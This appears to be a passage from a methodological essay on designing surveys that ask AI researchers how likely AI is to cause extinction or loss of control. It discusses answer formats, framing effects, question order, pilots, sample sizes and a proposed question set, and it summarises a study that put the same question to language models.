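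The remaining option is **comparison with known risks**. Morris and the institute suggested borrowing a method from the study of perception, in which people say only whether one thing is larger or smaller than another. Karger tried this on the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. On hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger then said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. So comparisons don't always lower people's estimates, and this one made hers much more accurate. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger stressed that nobody knew whether the method would help on average. An early study led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred participants, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts of rare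 events, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up.

A reader of Morris's post suggested a method that doesn't require respondents to know about lightning. They first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This resembles a two-stage logarithmic scale and probably has the same weakness, because the list of magnitudes must have endpoints.

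### Randomizing the format and confirming the answer

None of these formats has enough evidence behind it to be used alone in an expert survey. The designer should ask a random half of respondents for a percentage and the other half for odds, with no examples for either group. The software can then show each respondent their answer in the other format and let them revise it. Someone who enters 5% would read, "This is the same as 1 in 20, slightly less likely than tossing four heads in a row. Is that what you meant?" Someone who enters 1 in 30 million would read that this is about 0.000003%, or roughly the chance of tossing 25 heads in a row.

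Coin tosses can illustrate any small probability. The respondent's own answer determines the example, so the designer doesn't have to choose a list of examples that might bias everyone's answers in the same direction. People also misjudge long runs of heads, so the designer should test the wording first and record both the original and final answers.

The difference between the two groups' first answers would show how much the format affects experts' estimates. If their final answers agree, the confirmation step has removed that effect. If one group still has a median of 5% and the other 0.01%, the respondents have no settled belief at that level of precision, and it would be wrong to publish either figure alone. The ESPAI already assigns different versions of its questions at random, so the test would add only a few seconds per person.

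That experiment would measure the effect of the format but wouldn't show which format is more accurate. To test accuracy, the designer could use the same two formats to ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger suggests adding uncertainty gradually, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the odds. A format that does well on both questions would deserve more trust on a question about AI, although respondents can start from past deaths when estimating the risk from lightning and have no similar starting point for human extinction.

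## Answer categories, examples and question order

Most respondents to the 2023 ESPAI estimated the risk of disaster twice, the second time in the question about extinction or disempowerment near the end of the survey. For the first estimate, Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five descriptions of the long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This earlier question was required, and 2,704 people answered it.

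It closely resembles a question from an earlier survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report 170 responses collected in 2012 and 2013 from attendees of two sets of AI conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume only that machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and they described the worst category as "existential catastrophe".

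| Long-run impact | Müller and Bostrom, mean | ESPAI 2023, mean | ESPAI 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 28% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 9% | 5% |

Each person's answers add up to 100%, so the means do too. The medians add up to only 75%, because a minority who put most of their probability on one category raise its mean much more than its median.

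Müller and Bostrom added their last two categories together and wrote that experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%, or about one in three. Readers could easily mistake this for the probability of catastrophe, the "extremely bad" category alone, which was 18%. The mean for "extremely bad" was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 8% among the most-cited authors. Someone with no view, who gave each of the five categories 20%, would have put 40% on the two bad outcomes, more than the experts did.

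### Starting from an even split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people typically start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little toward what they believe. The probability they assign to an event therefore depends partly on how many categories the designer offers, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found this effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

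Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model such answers as a weighted combination. A simple version is:

reported probability = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*p*

Here *p* is the probability the respondent believes, *n* is the number of categories, and *w* is the weight on the even split, from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher believes that the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 1%, and *w* is 0.2:

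- With five categories, the answer is 0.2/5 + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8%.
- With two categories, "extremely bad" and "anything else", it is 0.2/2 + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%.

The same belief produces one answer more than twice the other. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to any AI survey.

A question's wording can have this effect even when the survey lists no categories. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. People may start from a probability of one in two if the wording makes them think of "hotter" and "not hotter", or one in seven if it makes them compare Sunday with each of the other six days. A plain question about whether AI will cause extinction suggests two categories, since extinction either happens or doesn't.

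Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't remove the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that untrained people's lower and upper estimates also depended on the number of categories.

In the ESPAI, the "extremely bad" category should include every outcome in the extinction question. The question with that category also assumes that very capable machines arrive, which should raise the risk if it changes it at all. Coherent respondents would therefore put at least as much probability on "extremely bad" as on extinction or disempowerment. But the mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the main extinction question. Partition dependence predicts a difference in this direction, since the question with the "extremely bad" category has five categories and the extinction question has two.

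However, the effect can't be very strong for most respondents. If *w* were 0.2 for everyone, nobody could answer a two-way question with less than 10%, but 53% of respondents did. Zhang and colleagues used the same five categories in their 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

The ESPAI's 2022 results are also hard to explain this way. The two formats were the same as in 2023, but the means were 14% for the category and 15.7% for the extinction question, a gap of less than two percentage points, compared with seven in 2023. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so that year's gap is uncertain, but chance probably doesn't account for all of the change.

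There is also little sign that thinking about the subject moves people away from an even split of 20% per outcome. Respondents who had thought more about the social impacts of advanced AI gave medians of 15%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from best outcome to worst. Those who had thought less gave 10%, 30%, 20%, 12% and 5%, which is slightly further from an even split. This evidence is weak because people can think about a subject without knowing much about it, and those who have thought hard about AI may really expect extreme outcomes.

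### Naming the ways it could happen

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People generally give a higher probability to a more detailed description of the same event. For example, they usually rate death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" as more likely than death from "an accident".

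In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" on the short list covered those three diagnoses, so its probability should have equaled the total for the three diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list. The averages were 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

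An even split could explain much of this result, because going from three categories to six reduces an equal share from 33% to 17%. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a man who had just had a heart attack, and each doctor estimated the probability of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
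| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, but the averages add up to 164%. If each doctor was comparing one outcome with "anything else", the formula above gives a total of 1 + *w*, so *w* would have to be 0.64. But then no average could be below 0.64/2 = 32%, and two were. Unless the weight varied a lot between outcomes, naming an outcome must also have made it seem more likely.

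The doctors weren't just overestimating whatever outcome they were asked about. The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues (2001) found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that answers to two complementary questions can add up to more or less than 100%.

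Support theory predicts that a question about extinction caused by "engineered diseases, wars fought with AI weapons, loss of control over AI, or anything else AI does" will get higher probability estimates than one about extinction caused by AI, although both cover the same event. The theory could help explain why the ESPAI question that names loss of control had a higher median than the broader one. Naming ways people might avoid disaster should lower the estimates.

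It is unclear which version would better measure a respondent's belief. A list may remind people of dangers they would have considered with more time, or it may make remote dangers seem vivid. In the heart attack case, the researchers could compare the estimates with published death rates, and they found that every group had overestimated the outcome it was asked about, but nobody can make that comparison for extinction. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend splitting up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A question that lists three ways AI could kill everyone should therefore also list some ways humanity could survive, such as governments stopping dangerous projects or engineers learning to control advanced systems.

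Lists can also affect answers about policy. The same team told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of those who read a list of five possible diagnoses, some of them serious, 32% recommended a head scan, compared with 20% of those who saw only sinusitis mentioned. Listing AI dangers just before asking whether governments should slow AI down may affect survey answers in the same way.

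Adding an example does not always change the answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI systems. The extra example made no detectable difference, but all respondents had already seen four others and were rating a priority rather than estimating a probability.

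### Different dates for nearly the same event

The ESPAI's largest framing effects concern when AI will reach human-level performance. The gap between the forecasts for every task and for every occupation has persisted through three surveys:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

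In 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

In an earlier version of their paper, Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap. One is that only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that some respondents may have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't.

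The questions leading up to the occupations version may matter most. Besides giving dates for particular jobs, respondents had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Full automation can't come before machines can do that job. People who answered about tasks didn't have to think of the hardest task first, so they may have pictured a more typical one.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the contrast between the 2047 and 2116 dates makes no sense, and that readers should mostly use 2047 and treat 2116 as meaningful only for comparison with other surveys with similar wording. He is right that the two dates can't both be good estimates of nearly the same event, but the answers don't show which to discard. The people who gave the later date had spent more time thinking about specific jobs, which could have corrected their optimism or made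 them focus too much on a few difficult cases.

The answer format also affected forecasts, as it had in the first ESPAI. In 2023, respondents who gave dates for set probabilities put a 50% chance of machines doing every task at 2040, while those who gave probabilities for three set dates put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they combined the two with equal weight. The milestones that AI has reached since 2023 could help show which is, because there are forecasts of each one in both formats.

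These results show that AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on wording, but a gap in years can't be converted directly into a gap in the probability of catastrophe. In the 2023 forecasts, the chance of machines doing every task by 2047 was 50%. The chance of their doing every occupation was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so by 2047 it was between 10% and 50%. The gap of almost seventy years between the two 50% dates therefore corresponds to a less than fivefold difference in probability in 2047.

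The effects were smaller for the catastrophe questions, since the five-category question and the three extinction questions all had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. This is reassuring about the wordings AI Impacts tried, but all four questions asked for percentages, and none listed several ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

### What earlier questions bring to mind

Earlier questions can also act as examples. In the experiment on the Monetary Control Bill, questions about inflation changed how people understood the bill that came next. In a survey about AI, questions about rogue machines or cures for cancer could have a similar effect if they come shortly before a question about catastrophe.

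At each stage of the ESPAI, AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of several questions or versions of a question. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which keeps the survey short. Because respondents don't choose which version they answer, a difference between two groups' answers comes from either the questions or chance.

In 2023 about half of the respondents answered questions about risks such as misinformation and inequality before the five-category question, which was the first to mention extinction. AI Impacts cites this to rebut the complaint that the survey concentrated on extinction and drove skeptics away. The rebuttal is good, but the earlier questions may have affected answers to the five-category question. Thinking about everyday harms could have led respondents to move probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", or it could have made AI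 seem more dangerous in general.

Question order may help explain why the mean for "extremely bad" fell between 2022 and 2023 while the mean for the extinction question barely moved. Between the two surveys, AI Impacts added questions about risks and changed the order and flow of the questionnaire. It also invited researchers from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to those of researchers from the original two. If the new order lowered the 2023 answers, respondents who saw the list of risks first should have given "extremely bad" a lower probability than those who didn't. Anyone can test this, because the anonymized answers are public and respondents were chosen at random to see the list.

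Question order also makes it harder to interpret the matching medians of 5% for the five-category question and the main extinction question. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or something similar. But the same people answered both questions within minutes, and someone who had typed 5 for the first might type it again to be consistent. The two means were very different, though, so many people can't have just repeated their first answer.

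Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches, such as neural networks or robotics, might contribute most to human-level AI, so that people would think about what human-level AI would require before estimating when it would arrive. They also avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated the questionnaire with a particular group. Both choices are sensible, but because everyone received the same opening question, there is no way to tell how much it changed the answers.

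### Testing the categories and the order

A survey should offer as many good categories as bad ones and describe them in equal detail. The ESPAI's five categories are balanced in number, but their examples are not equally extreme. The example for "extremely good" is "rapid growth in human flourishing", which is much milder than "human extinction", the example for "extremely bad". A respondent who fears a permanent worldwide dictatorship might put it under "on balance bad" because it seems less severe than extinction.

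Even a balanced list isn't neutral. An even split gives "extremely bad" 20% with five categories and 50% with two, and neither is a better starting point for a belief about catastrophe. The best remedy is to give a random half of respondents five categories and the other half two, using the same definition of "extremely bad" and the same assumptions about the future. In the worked example, the two answers differed by six percentage points. In a survey as large as the 2023 ESPAI, with about 1,300 people in each group and answers as varied as those to its extinction question, researchers would have about a four in five chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between the means. If the formats give different results, the designer should publish both.

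Random order helps with both answer categories and questions. The software can shuffle a list of unrelated risks for each respondent, but it should reverse a scale that runs from good to bad rather than shuffle it, because a shuffled scale would be confusing. Half the respondents, chosen at random, should get the catastrophe question before any list of risks or benefits, and the other half afterward. The first group's answers are the better measure of the views people brought to the survey, and the difference between the groups shows how much the list affects answers.

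Designers should also check whether answers are coherent. In 2023, about 200 of the 2,752 people who gave dates or probabilities for AI milestones said at least once that an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some of them gave probabilities that added up to 100%, which suggests that they had treated the three dates as separate categories. Grace and colleagues excluded these answers, but showing respondents the conflict and letting them correct it would be better.

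Asking about nested outcomes can reduce the effect of partition dependence. Suppose someone believes there is a 1% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of either extinction or permanent loss of control. If they treat each question as a choice between two possibilities and give the even split a weight *w* of 0.2, they will answer 10.8% and 12.4%. Both answers are far too high, but they differ by 1.6 points, close to the 2-point difference in the person's beliefs, because subtraction cancels the even split. Clemen and Ulu explore this property of their model as a way to reduce the bias. The method works only if *w* is the same for both questions. Rounding could easily hide such a small difference in one person's answers, so researchers should apply it to group means.

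## Testing the questions before and during the survey

Designers can easily fix most faults in a question before the invitations go out, but can do little about them afterward. They usually have experts check the definitions first, then listen to people think aloud as they answer, and then run a small pilot. In the main survey, software randomly assigns respondents different wordings, and a few weeks later some respondents answer the same questions again.

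Mistakes in the first round of a repeated survey tend to stay in later rounds. When the ESPAI asks for probabilities by set dates, it usually asks about 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but in 2016 the question about machines doing every task used 40 years instead of 50 by mistake. Grace and colleagues kept the 40 years in later surveys so that the results would stay comparable. This does little harm, but the same reasoning would justify keeping a badly defined outcome. For two other questions in 2023, they gave a random half of respondents the old wording and the other half a new one. This is a better solution because answers to the old wording continue the series, and comparing the two halves shows the effect of the new wording.

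### Reviewing the definitions

Reviewers can test a definition by separately deciding which of the same borderline cases it covers. This is a better test than asking them whether the definition is clear, since they can all find it clear and still understand different things by it. For example, ten reviewers might read a definition of disempowerment, and then a description of a rich, healthy humanity that can never take power back from AI. If six count this outcome as disempowerment and four don't, the definition needs work. The reviewers should include people who disagree about AI risk, because each side is likely to notice assumptions that the other takes for granted.

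Improving a definition can make the results harder to compare with older ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that revised some of the ESPAI's questions. The 2016 ESPAI had asked when a leading lab *could* build an AI system that does a given task, such as writing a bestselling novel. The 2019 survey asked when someone would have built one and made it public, which is much easier to check. But respondents who gave a later date in 2019 might have expected slower progress, or they might have allowed for the delay between being able to build a system and doing so publicly. Only an earlier date clearly showed a change of view, and forecasts for 13 of the 18 repeated tasks moved earlier.

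### Think-aloud interviews

In a think-aloud interview, someone says what they are thinking as they take the survey, and the interviewer mostly just keeps them talking. Afterward the interviewer asks questions such as "What did 'disempowerment' mean to you there?" and "How did you get from that to 5%?" A person who says, "Well, it's pretty unlikely, so, five," seems to have picked a number to fit a general impression, which nobody could tell from the survey data alone.

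Interviews probably understate how often busy respondents settle for the first number that comes to mind, because people are likely to take more care when they know someone is listening than when they are alone. Respondents are also less reliable at explaining where a number came from than at explaining how they understood a word.

A designer can work out roughly how many interviews to hold. If a share *f* of respondents would misread a question, the chance that at least one of *n* interviewees does so is

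1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Ten interviews have a 65% chance of revealing a misreading that affects one respondent in ten. Twenty interviews have an 88% chance, and 29 are needed to reach 95%. These figures assume that the interviewees resemble the people who will take the survey and that the interviewer recognizes the misreading. Interviews are much worse at showing how common a problem is. If two people in twenty misread a question, the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%.

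AI Impacts asked test respondents to take the ESPAI while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they were working out their answers. Grace and colleagues say they tested new questions for the 2023 survey in interviews with AI researchers and students. Their description of these tests omits the number of interviews, the interviewers' questions and the changes they made as a result. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone checked how people understand "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the phrase on which the headline figure depends.

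The interviews may have helped to explain the gap between forecasts for every task and for every occupation. Grace and colleagues, drawing on their experience of testing questions, suggested that some people took the occupations question to be about adoption, despite its instructions. If they are right, people can misread a question even when its instructions look clear, and the interviews revealed a problem that expert reviewers could easily have missed.

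### The pilot

In a pilot, researchers send the finished survey to a small random part of the sample. This can reveal faults in the software as well as in the questions. In the 2019 survey, a technical error kept some respondents from seeing some of the questions, and Zhang and colleagues had to send a corrected version five months later.

Strange patterns in the answers can also be a sign that people misunderstood a question. The 2023 ESPAI included a question about how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as funding or researchers' effort. Grace and colleagues got many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. A pilot with a hundred answers might well have shown the same pattern while there was still time to rewrite the question.

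An earlier survey can serve as a pilot for the next one if the designer acts on its results. In the 2022 ESPAI, 5% of respondents (38 of 711) gave at least one impossible forecast, in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. The share rose to 7% in 2023, so any changes AI Impacts made between the two surveys didn't make this error less common.

The purpose of the ESPAI's 2023 pilot was to test payment. AI Impacts offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another, and began inviting everyone else four days later. Four days was long enough to compare response rates but left little time to find and fix a misunderstood question.

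Checking for impossible answers doesn't catch people who misread a question but type a number between 0 and 100. Grace and colleagues excluded only two answers to the extinction questions, both outside that range. Their survey also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and between 2 and 22 people per scenario chose the option "I don't understand". A pilot of the extinction question should offer the same option, with a box where people can say what confused them.

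### Random wordings and how many people they need

Interviews and pilots can show that people misread a question, but they are too small to show how much a change of wording affects the results. The main survey can show this if it assigns respondents to different wordings at random.

Suppose that with one wording, 40% of researchers would give AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and with another wording 50% would. The number of people needed for each wording is about

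*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance that the test finds a difference when the wordings make none. The 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The required sample is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 people per wording. If 15% of researchers reply, as in the 2023 ESPAI, the designer has to invite about 2,570 people per wording.

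Small differences require much larger samples to detect. To tell 40% from 45%, the designer needs about 1,530 respondents per wording, which means inviting about 20,400 people in total. The 2023 ESPAI had only 18,459 working email addresses, even though it tried to reach everyone who had published at six leading venues in a year.

The ESPAI's own test of question wording rules out a huge effect from narrowing the extinction question to loss of control, but not a moderate one. It therefore gives only limited support to AI Impacts's claim that the survey's central finding is "robust across question variants". Given the number of people who answered the two versions in 2023, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.7 percentage points in the share answering 10% or more. The observed difference was four points. Allowing for chance, the effect of the narrower wording could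 have been anywhere from lowering the share by about one point to raising it by almost nine. In 2022, when about 150 people answered each version, the survey could reliably have detected only a difference of about 16 points or more.

A survey designer can test several features with one sample. The software can independently assign each respondent to percentages or odds, to a catastrophe question before or after a list of risks, and to a question with or without named causes. That makes eight versions of the survey, but each option still goes to half of all respondents, so 770 people are enough to test each feature for a ten-point difference. Testing whether two features reinforce each other takes a much larger sample.

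### Asking the same people again

To find out whether individuals would give the same answer twice, the designer has to ask some of the same people again in the same words, because random assignment only compares groups. After an hour, people will remember what they typed, and after three years they may have good reasons to have changed their minds. A reasonable compromise is to wait two to six weeks and end the second survey with a question about whether anything changed their view in the meantime.

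Zhang and colleagues used a much longer interval, writing in 2019 to all 352 people who had taken the 2016 ESPAI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 with earlier answers. Among these 49 people, the combined forecast of when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The forecast was 2058 in the full 2016 sample and 2060 among researchers newly contacted in 2019, though the new group was asked about a slightly easier milestone, machines doing almost all tasks. Those two figures alone might suggest that opinions had barely changed. With only 49 people, however, the 14-year shift could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that their views had changed.

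The recontacted researchers also estimated the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in both 2016 and 2019. But Zhang and colleagues combined their 2019 answers with those of the new respondents, so the median of 2% doesn't show whether individuals changed their answers.

Other studies have asked the same people about catastrophe more than once, including the XPT, the survey at Harvard, and the project with skeptical and concerned forecasters. In all of these, participants debated the risk or heard a talk about it between their answers, so the studies are useful for studying persuasion but can't show how steady answers are when nobody is trying to change them.

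AI Impacts may be able to run a better test with data it already has. Some researchers probably took the ESPAI in both 2022 and 2023, and both surveys included the five-category question. If AI Impacts can still match their answers without breaking its promise of anonymity, it could report how much each person's probability for "extremely bad" changed in a little over a year.

The result would affect how people interpret the spread of answers. Reliability is often expressed as the share of the variance in answers that comes from lasting differences between people rather than changes from one occasion to the next. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points for the main ESPAI question. If reliability were 0.5, the standard deviation of people's lasting views would be 23 × √0.5, or about 16 points. Some of the researchers who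 look like committed pessimists would then have given an answer closer to the mean if asked a month later, and some others would have given a high one.

### Whether answers group by outcome or by format

A respondent's answers can be perfectly consistent and still reflect how they use percentages more than what they think about AI. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which can detect this problem. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, and check whether results agree more when they share a trait or when they share a method.

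In a survey on AI catastrophe, the traits would be beliefs about different outcomes and the methods would be answer formats. Each person would estimate the probability of three outcomes by 2100:

- AI causes human extinction.
- AI takes permanent control, but people survive.
- A nuclear war that AI did not cause kills more than a tenth of humanity.

They would do so once in percentages and once in odds, giving six answers per person and 15 pairs of questions to compare. The researchers would then calculate a rank correlation for each pair. This is close to 1 if the people who give the highest answers to one question also give the highest answers to the other, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Using ranks prevents a few very large percentages from dominating the result. The invented numbers below show two possible patterns.

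| Questions compared | Number of pairs | Answers group by outcome | Answers group by format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome, different formats | 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Different outcomes, same format | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Different outcomes, different formats | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the survey measures separate beliefs about each outcome, answers should group by outcome. People who give unusually high percentages for AI extinction should also give it unusually high odds, and their answers about nuclear war should predict neither well. If answers group by format instead, someone's percentage for AI extinction predicts their percentage for nuclear war better than it predicts their odds for AI extinction. The survey would then mostly be measuring habits, such as typing 5 for anything unlikely.

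Beliefs about extinction and loss of control should be related because both depend on how powerful AI becomes, so a high correlation between them is not a bad sign. The question about nuclear war is a clearer test. Some people are pessimistic about everything, but their pessimism should appear in both formats, while a habit of typing 5 should appear only in percentages. An asteroid strike would be a less useful comparison than nuclear war, because everyone who knows the scientific estimate would give nearly the same answer, leaving little variation to correlate.

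The designer should ask the two sets of questions a few weeks apart so that people don't convert their first answer into the other format. The study can then also serve as the repeat measurement. Some respondents, chosen at random, switch formats, and the rest get the same format twice. If the rank correlation for AI extinction is about 0.6 in both groups, the change of format has added no inconsistency. Without the group that keeps the same format, researchers might mistake ordinary unreliability for an effect of the format. About 150 people in each group would be enough for a rough answer, since a correlation of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 0.12 either way.

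Correlations don't detect a shift that changes everyone's answers by the same factor. If everyone's odds were exactly a thousand times lower than their percentages, the order of their answers would be the same and the correlation would be perfect. This design therefore can't replace the random comparison of formats, which reveals shifts like the one among college graduates, whose median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

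### Agreement among language models

Consistent answers can come from a shared source rather than a shared judgment. In November 2026, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena put the main ESPAI question to 241 language models from 33 developers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). He asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting.

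| | AI researchers (2023 ESPAI) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models agree with one another far more closely than the researchers do. They also become quite reliable with repetition. The reliability of a single answer was 0.54, but averaging over five answers raised it to 0.85. This is what a standard formula for averaging *k* answers predicts, where *r* is the reliability of one answer:

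*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] = (5 × 0.54) / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85

The models' agreement doesn't show that they have assessed the risk, because they could all share the same error. Their training data may well include the ESPAI question and its published results. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and concluded that the answers are probably not independent judgments. The 18% is only suggestive, because a model can cite a poll to support a number it would have given anyway, or repeat a poll's number without citing it. Newer models agreed even more closely than older ones, which could mean that they understand the subject better or that they share more of their training data.

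Simple copying doesn't easily explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical answer rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk doesn't rule out that capable models' estimates reflect information about what AI can do, but nothing in the study shows that they do. A good test would be to train a model on text with all published estimates removed, and then ask it the question.

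Even the comparison with the researchers isn't exact. Kauk's message followed the ESPAI question with descriptions of four ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including bioterrorism and AI systems that seek power, and a request to pick the most likely cause. The ESPAI's extinction questions had no such list, although about half of the researchers had rated the eleven scenarios earlier in the survey, including engineered viruses and a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. Naming causes right beside the question may have raised the models' answers.

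Researchers may also copy published estimates. Someone who remembers reading that AI experts put the risk at 5% may type 5, and the next survey will seem to confirm the last one. Copying can't fully explain the ESPAI's stability, because the median for "extremely bad" was already 5% in 2016, before any ESPAI results existed. But it may be a bigger problem now that the figure is famous. A survey can check for it by asking people which estimates they had in mind.

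### A model question set

The following set combines these precautions in an introduction and six items. It should come before any list of AI's risks or benefits.

| Part | Wording | Flaw it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "Consider all possible futures, including those in which AI stops advancing. Allow for whatever you expect governments, companies and safety researchers to do. AI *causes* an outcome if it would not have happened by the deadline had AI never advanced beyond the systems of December 2026. Misuse, war, accidents and loss of control all count." | Respondents assume different conditions, forget about regulation, or disagree about what counts as AI's doing |
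| 1. Prior view | "Before today, did you have a view on how likely AI is to cause human extinction?" | Readers mistake answers that people made up on the spot for settled beliefs |
| 2. Extinction | "What is the probability that AI will cause human extinction by the end of 2100? Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 living humans remain, on Earth or elsewhere." | Headlines report a broader outcome as extinction, or respondents choose their own deadline |
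| 3. Extinction or loss of control | "What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI will either cause human extinction or take lasting control? Lasting control means that AI systems make the final decisions about laws, armed force and most resources for at least 100 years, starting by the end of 2100, and no group of people is able to overrule them or switch them off. This counts even if people are content or gave up control willingly." | Respondents define disempowerment differently, or the survey misses futures in which people survive without control |
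| 4. Range | "What are the lowest and highest probabilities you would consider reasonable for question 2?" | A single number hides how unsure the respondent is |
| 5. Comparison | "What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, a nuclear war that AI did not cause will kill more than 10% of humanity?" | Respondents give the same small number for every unlikely disaster |
| 6. Follow-up | In one box: "What did you imagine happening when you answered question 3?" In another: "Which other people's estimates, if any, did you have in mind?" | Respondents misread the question without anyone noticing, or repeat a published figure |

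A random half of respondents answer items 2 to 5 in percentages and the other half in odds, and everyone confirms their answers in the other format. The software also flags any answer to item 3 that is lower than the answer to item 2, so that respondents can correct it.

The introduction names a month because "today's systems" would mean something different each time researchers repeated the survey. For the same reason, a survey that will run for many years might replace "by the end of 2100" with "within the next 75 years".

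Nobody has tested these questions on AI researchers, and interviews would probably lead to changes. Respondents are most likely to have trouble with the definition of "causes", because it asks them to compare the future they expect with one in which AI stopped advancing in 2026. Interviewers could ask each person whether a nuclear war that started because of a faulty AI warning would count, and why. If many people get this wrong, the introduction should include it as an example. Some respondents will skim item 3 because it is long, so interviewers should also ask people to explain the definition of lasting control in their own words.

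## Choosing respondents and checking that they understand the question alike

A survey's median describes the beliefs of the people who answered, so a designer has to decide whose beliefs to measure before choosing whom to invite. News reports tend to call all respondents "AI experts", whether they train image classifiers or write policy papers about human extinction.

### Whose belief the number describes

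A survey's sampling frame is the list of people its researchers could invite. For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues built theirs from about 21,800 names on a year's papers at six leading venues. They found email addresses for 92% of these people and wrote to every address. Because a public rule determines who counts as an expert, the researchers can't pick people who agree with them. But the rule leaves out company researchers who don't publish. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that it also leaves out the main AI ethics conferences.

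*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used a more mixed list of 1,090 people. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and participants in a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, where Field was also a fellow. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements. Despite the paper's title, Field didn't ask them for a probability.

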